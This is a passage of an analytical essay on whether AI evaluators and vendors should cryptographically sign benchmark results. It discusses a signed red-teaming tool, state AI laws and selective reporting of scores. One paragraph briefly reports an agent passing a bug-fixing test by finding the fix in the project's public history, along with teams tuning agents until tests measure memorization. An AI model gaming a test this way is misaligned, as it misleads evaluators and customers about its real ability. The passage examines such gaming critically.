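Ansari classifies ordinary evaluation reports as ready for use and cryptographically attestable results as needing research, a category that means a wait of roughly five to ten years. That seems too pessimistic for signatures, since a vendor could already sign its reports with existing software. The estimate makes more sense for mathematical proofs that a large model achieved its reported score, though FlashProve has since brought even these closer to practical use.

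Vendors also have experience with signing. According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google sign the reasoning that some of their models return to customers' software, so that their own servers can recognize it when the software sends it back. Outsiders can't use these signatures to establish where a text came from, but the practice shows that signing a model's output is routine for companies of this size.

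Some smaller products do sign their results. Akka's *Signed evidence* describes a tool that red-teams a customer's AI agent, meaning it attacks the agent to find weaknesses. After every run, the tool produces a signed in-toto statement in a DSSE envelope. The statement identifies the experiment, data set, model, types of attack and version of each scoring rule, and includes a digest of the final report. The statement is close to the result record in the running example.

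Akka says that the bundle contains the outcome of every attempt, but its list of signed fields does not include outcomes. If the outcomes are in the final report, the signature covers them through the report's digest, and an auditor needs the whole report to check one attempt. The customer signs with the key that it uses for its own software releases. The signature therefore shows that the customer vouches for a test of its own product, which is weaker evidence than an outside evaluator's signature. Akka offers the feature on request and warns that it may change without notice.

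The main duties in recent American state laws give AI developers little reason to sign evaluation results, because developers can fulfill them without doing so. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois audits look like the best opportunity to introduce signatures, because readers may get an auditor's findings from the audited company.

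### Whether altered scores matter enough

Signing evaluation results may solve only a minor problem, since altered scores seem to be rare, while badly designed tests and selective reporting are common.

The known cases mostly fit this view, and all the results described below could have valid signatures. Meta tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena without needing to forge anything. Liu and Sharma attribute much of the trouble in machine-learning research to varying baselines, unequal comparisons and undeclared changes. Wattamwar and colleagues describe an agent that can pass a bug-fixing test by finding the fix in the project's public history. They also describe teams that adjust an agent after each failed question until the test measures little more than memorization.

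It is hard to know how often scores are altered, because an altered score without a signature looks like any other. If the model is famous, somebody would probably notice, since thousands of people can compare a copied figure with the one on the developer's own page. Signing is most useful for confidential reports that go from an evaluator to a developer and then to a customer. Far fewer people read these, and the developer could raise a score from 82% to 86% and the customer might never see the original.

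Supporters of signing can also reply that it takes little work, even including protecting the key and maintaining certificates and timestamps.

They argue more convincingly that the checks against selective reporting depend on signatures. Suppose the evaluator posts an unsigned manifest with ten runs, two go badly, and the page later lists only eight. A reader who saved the first version can't prove it is genuine without the evaluator's signature. Random checks of the questions depend on a signed commitment in the same way.

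This argument doesn't extend to badly designed tests. Experts can find a wrong answer key or a leaked solution without any cryptography.

Readers may also take a signature to mean more than it does. Akka already says that compliance reviewers read its signed bundle as proof that a test took place, although a company could sign a bundle for a test it never ran. If the large vendors began to sign their scores and changed nothing else, a score chosen as the best of ten runs might look more reliable than before because it was signed.

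Evaluators should therefore start signing their results, which takes little effort, but spend most of their time on the tests. A customer or regulator that can make only one demand should ask for a signed manifest before testing and a signed record of every run on it, because a signature on only the final score would not address the more common problem.
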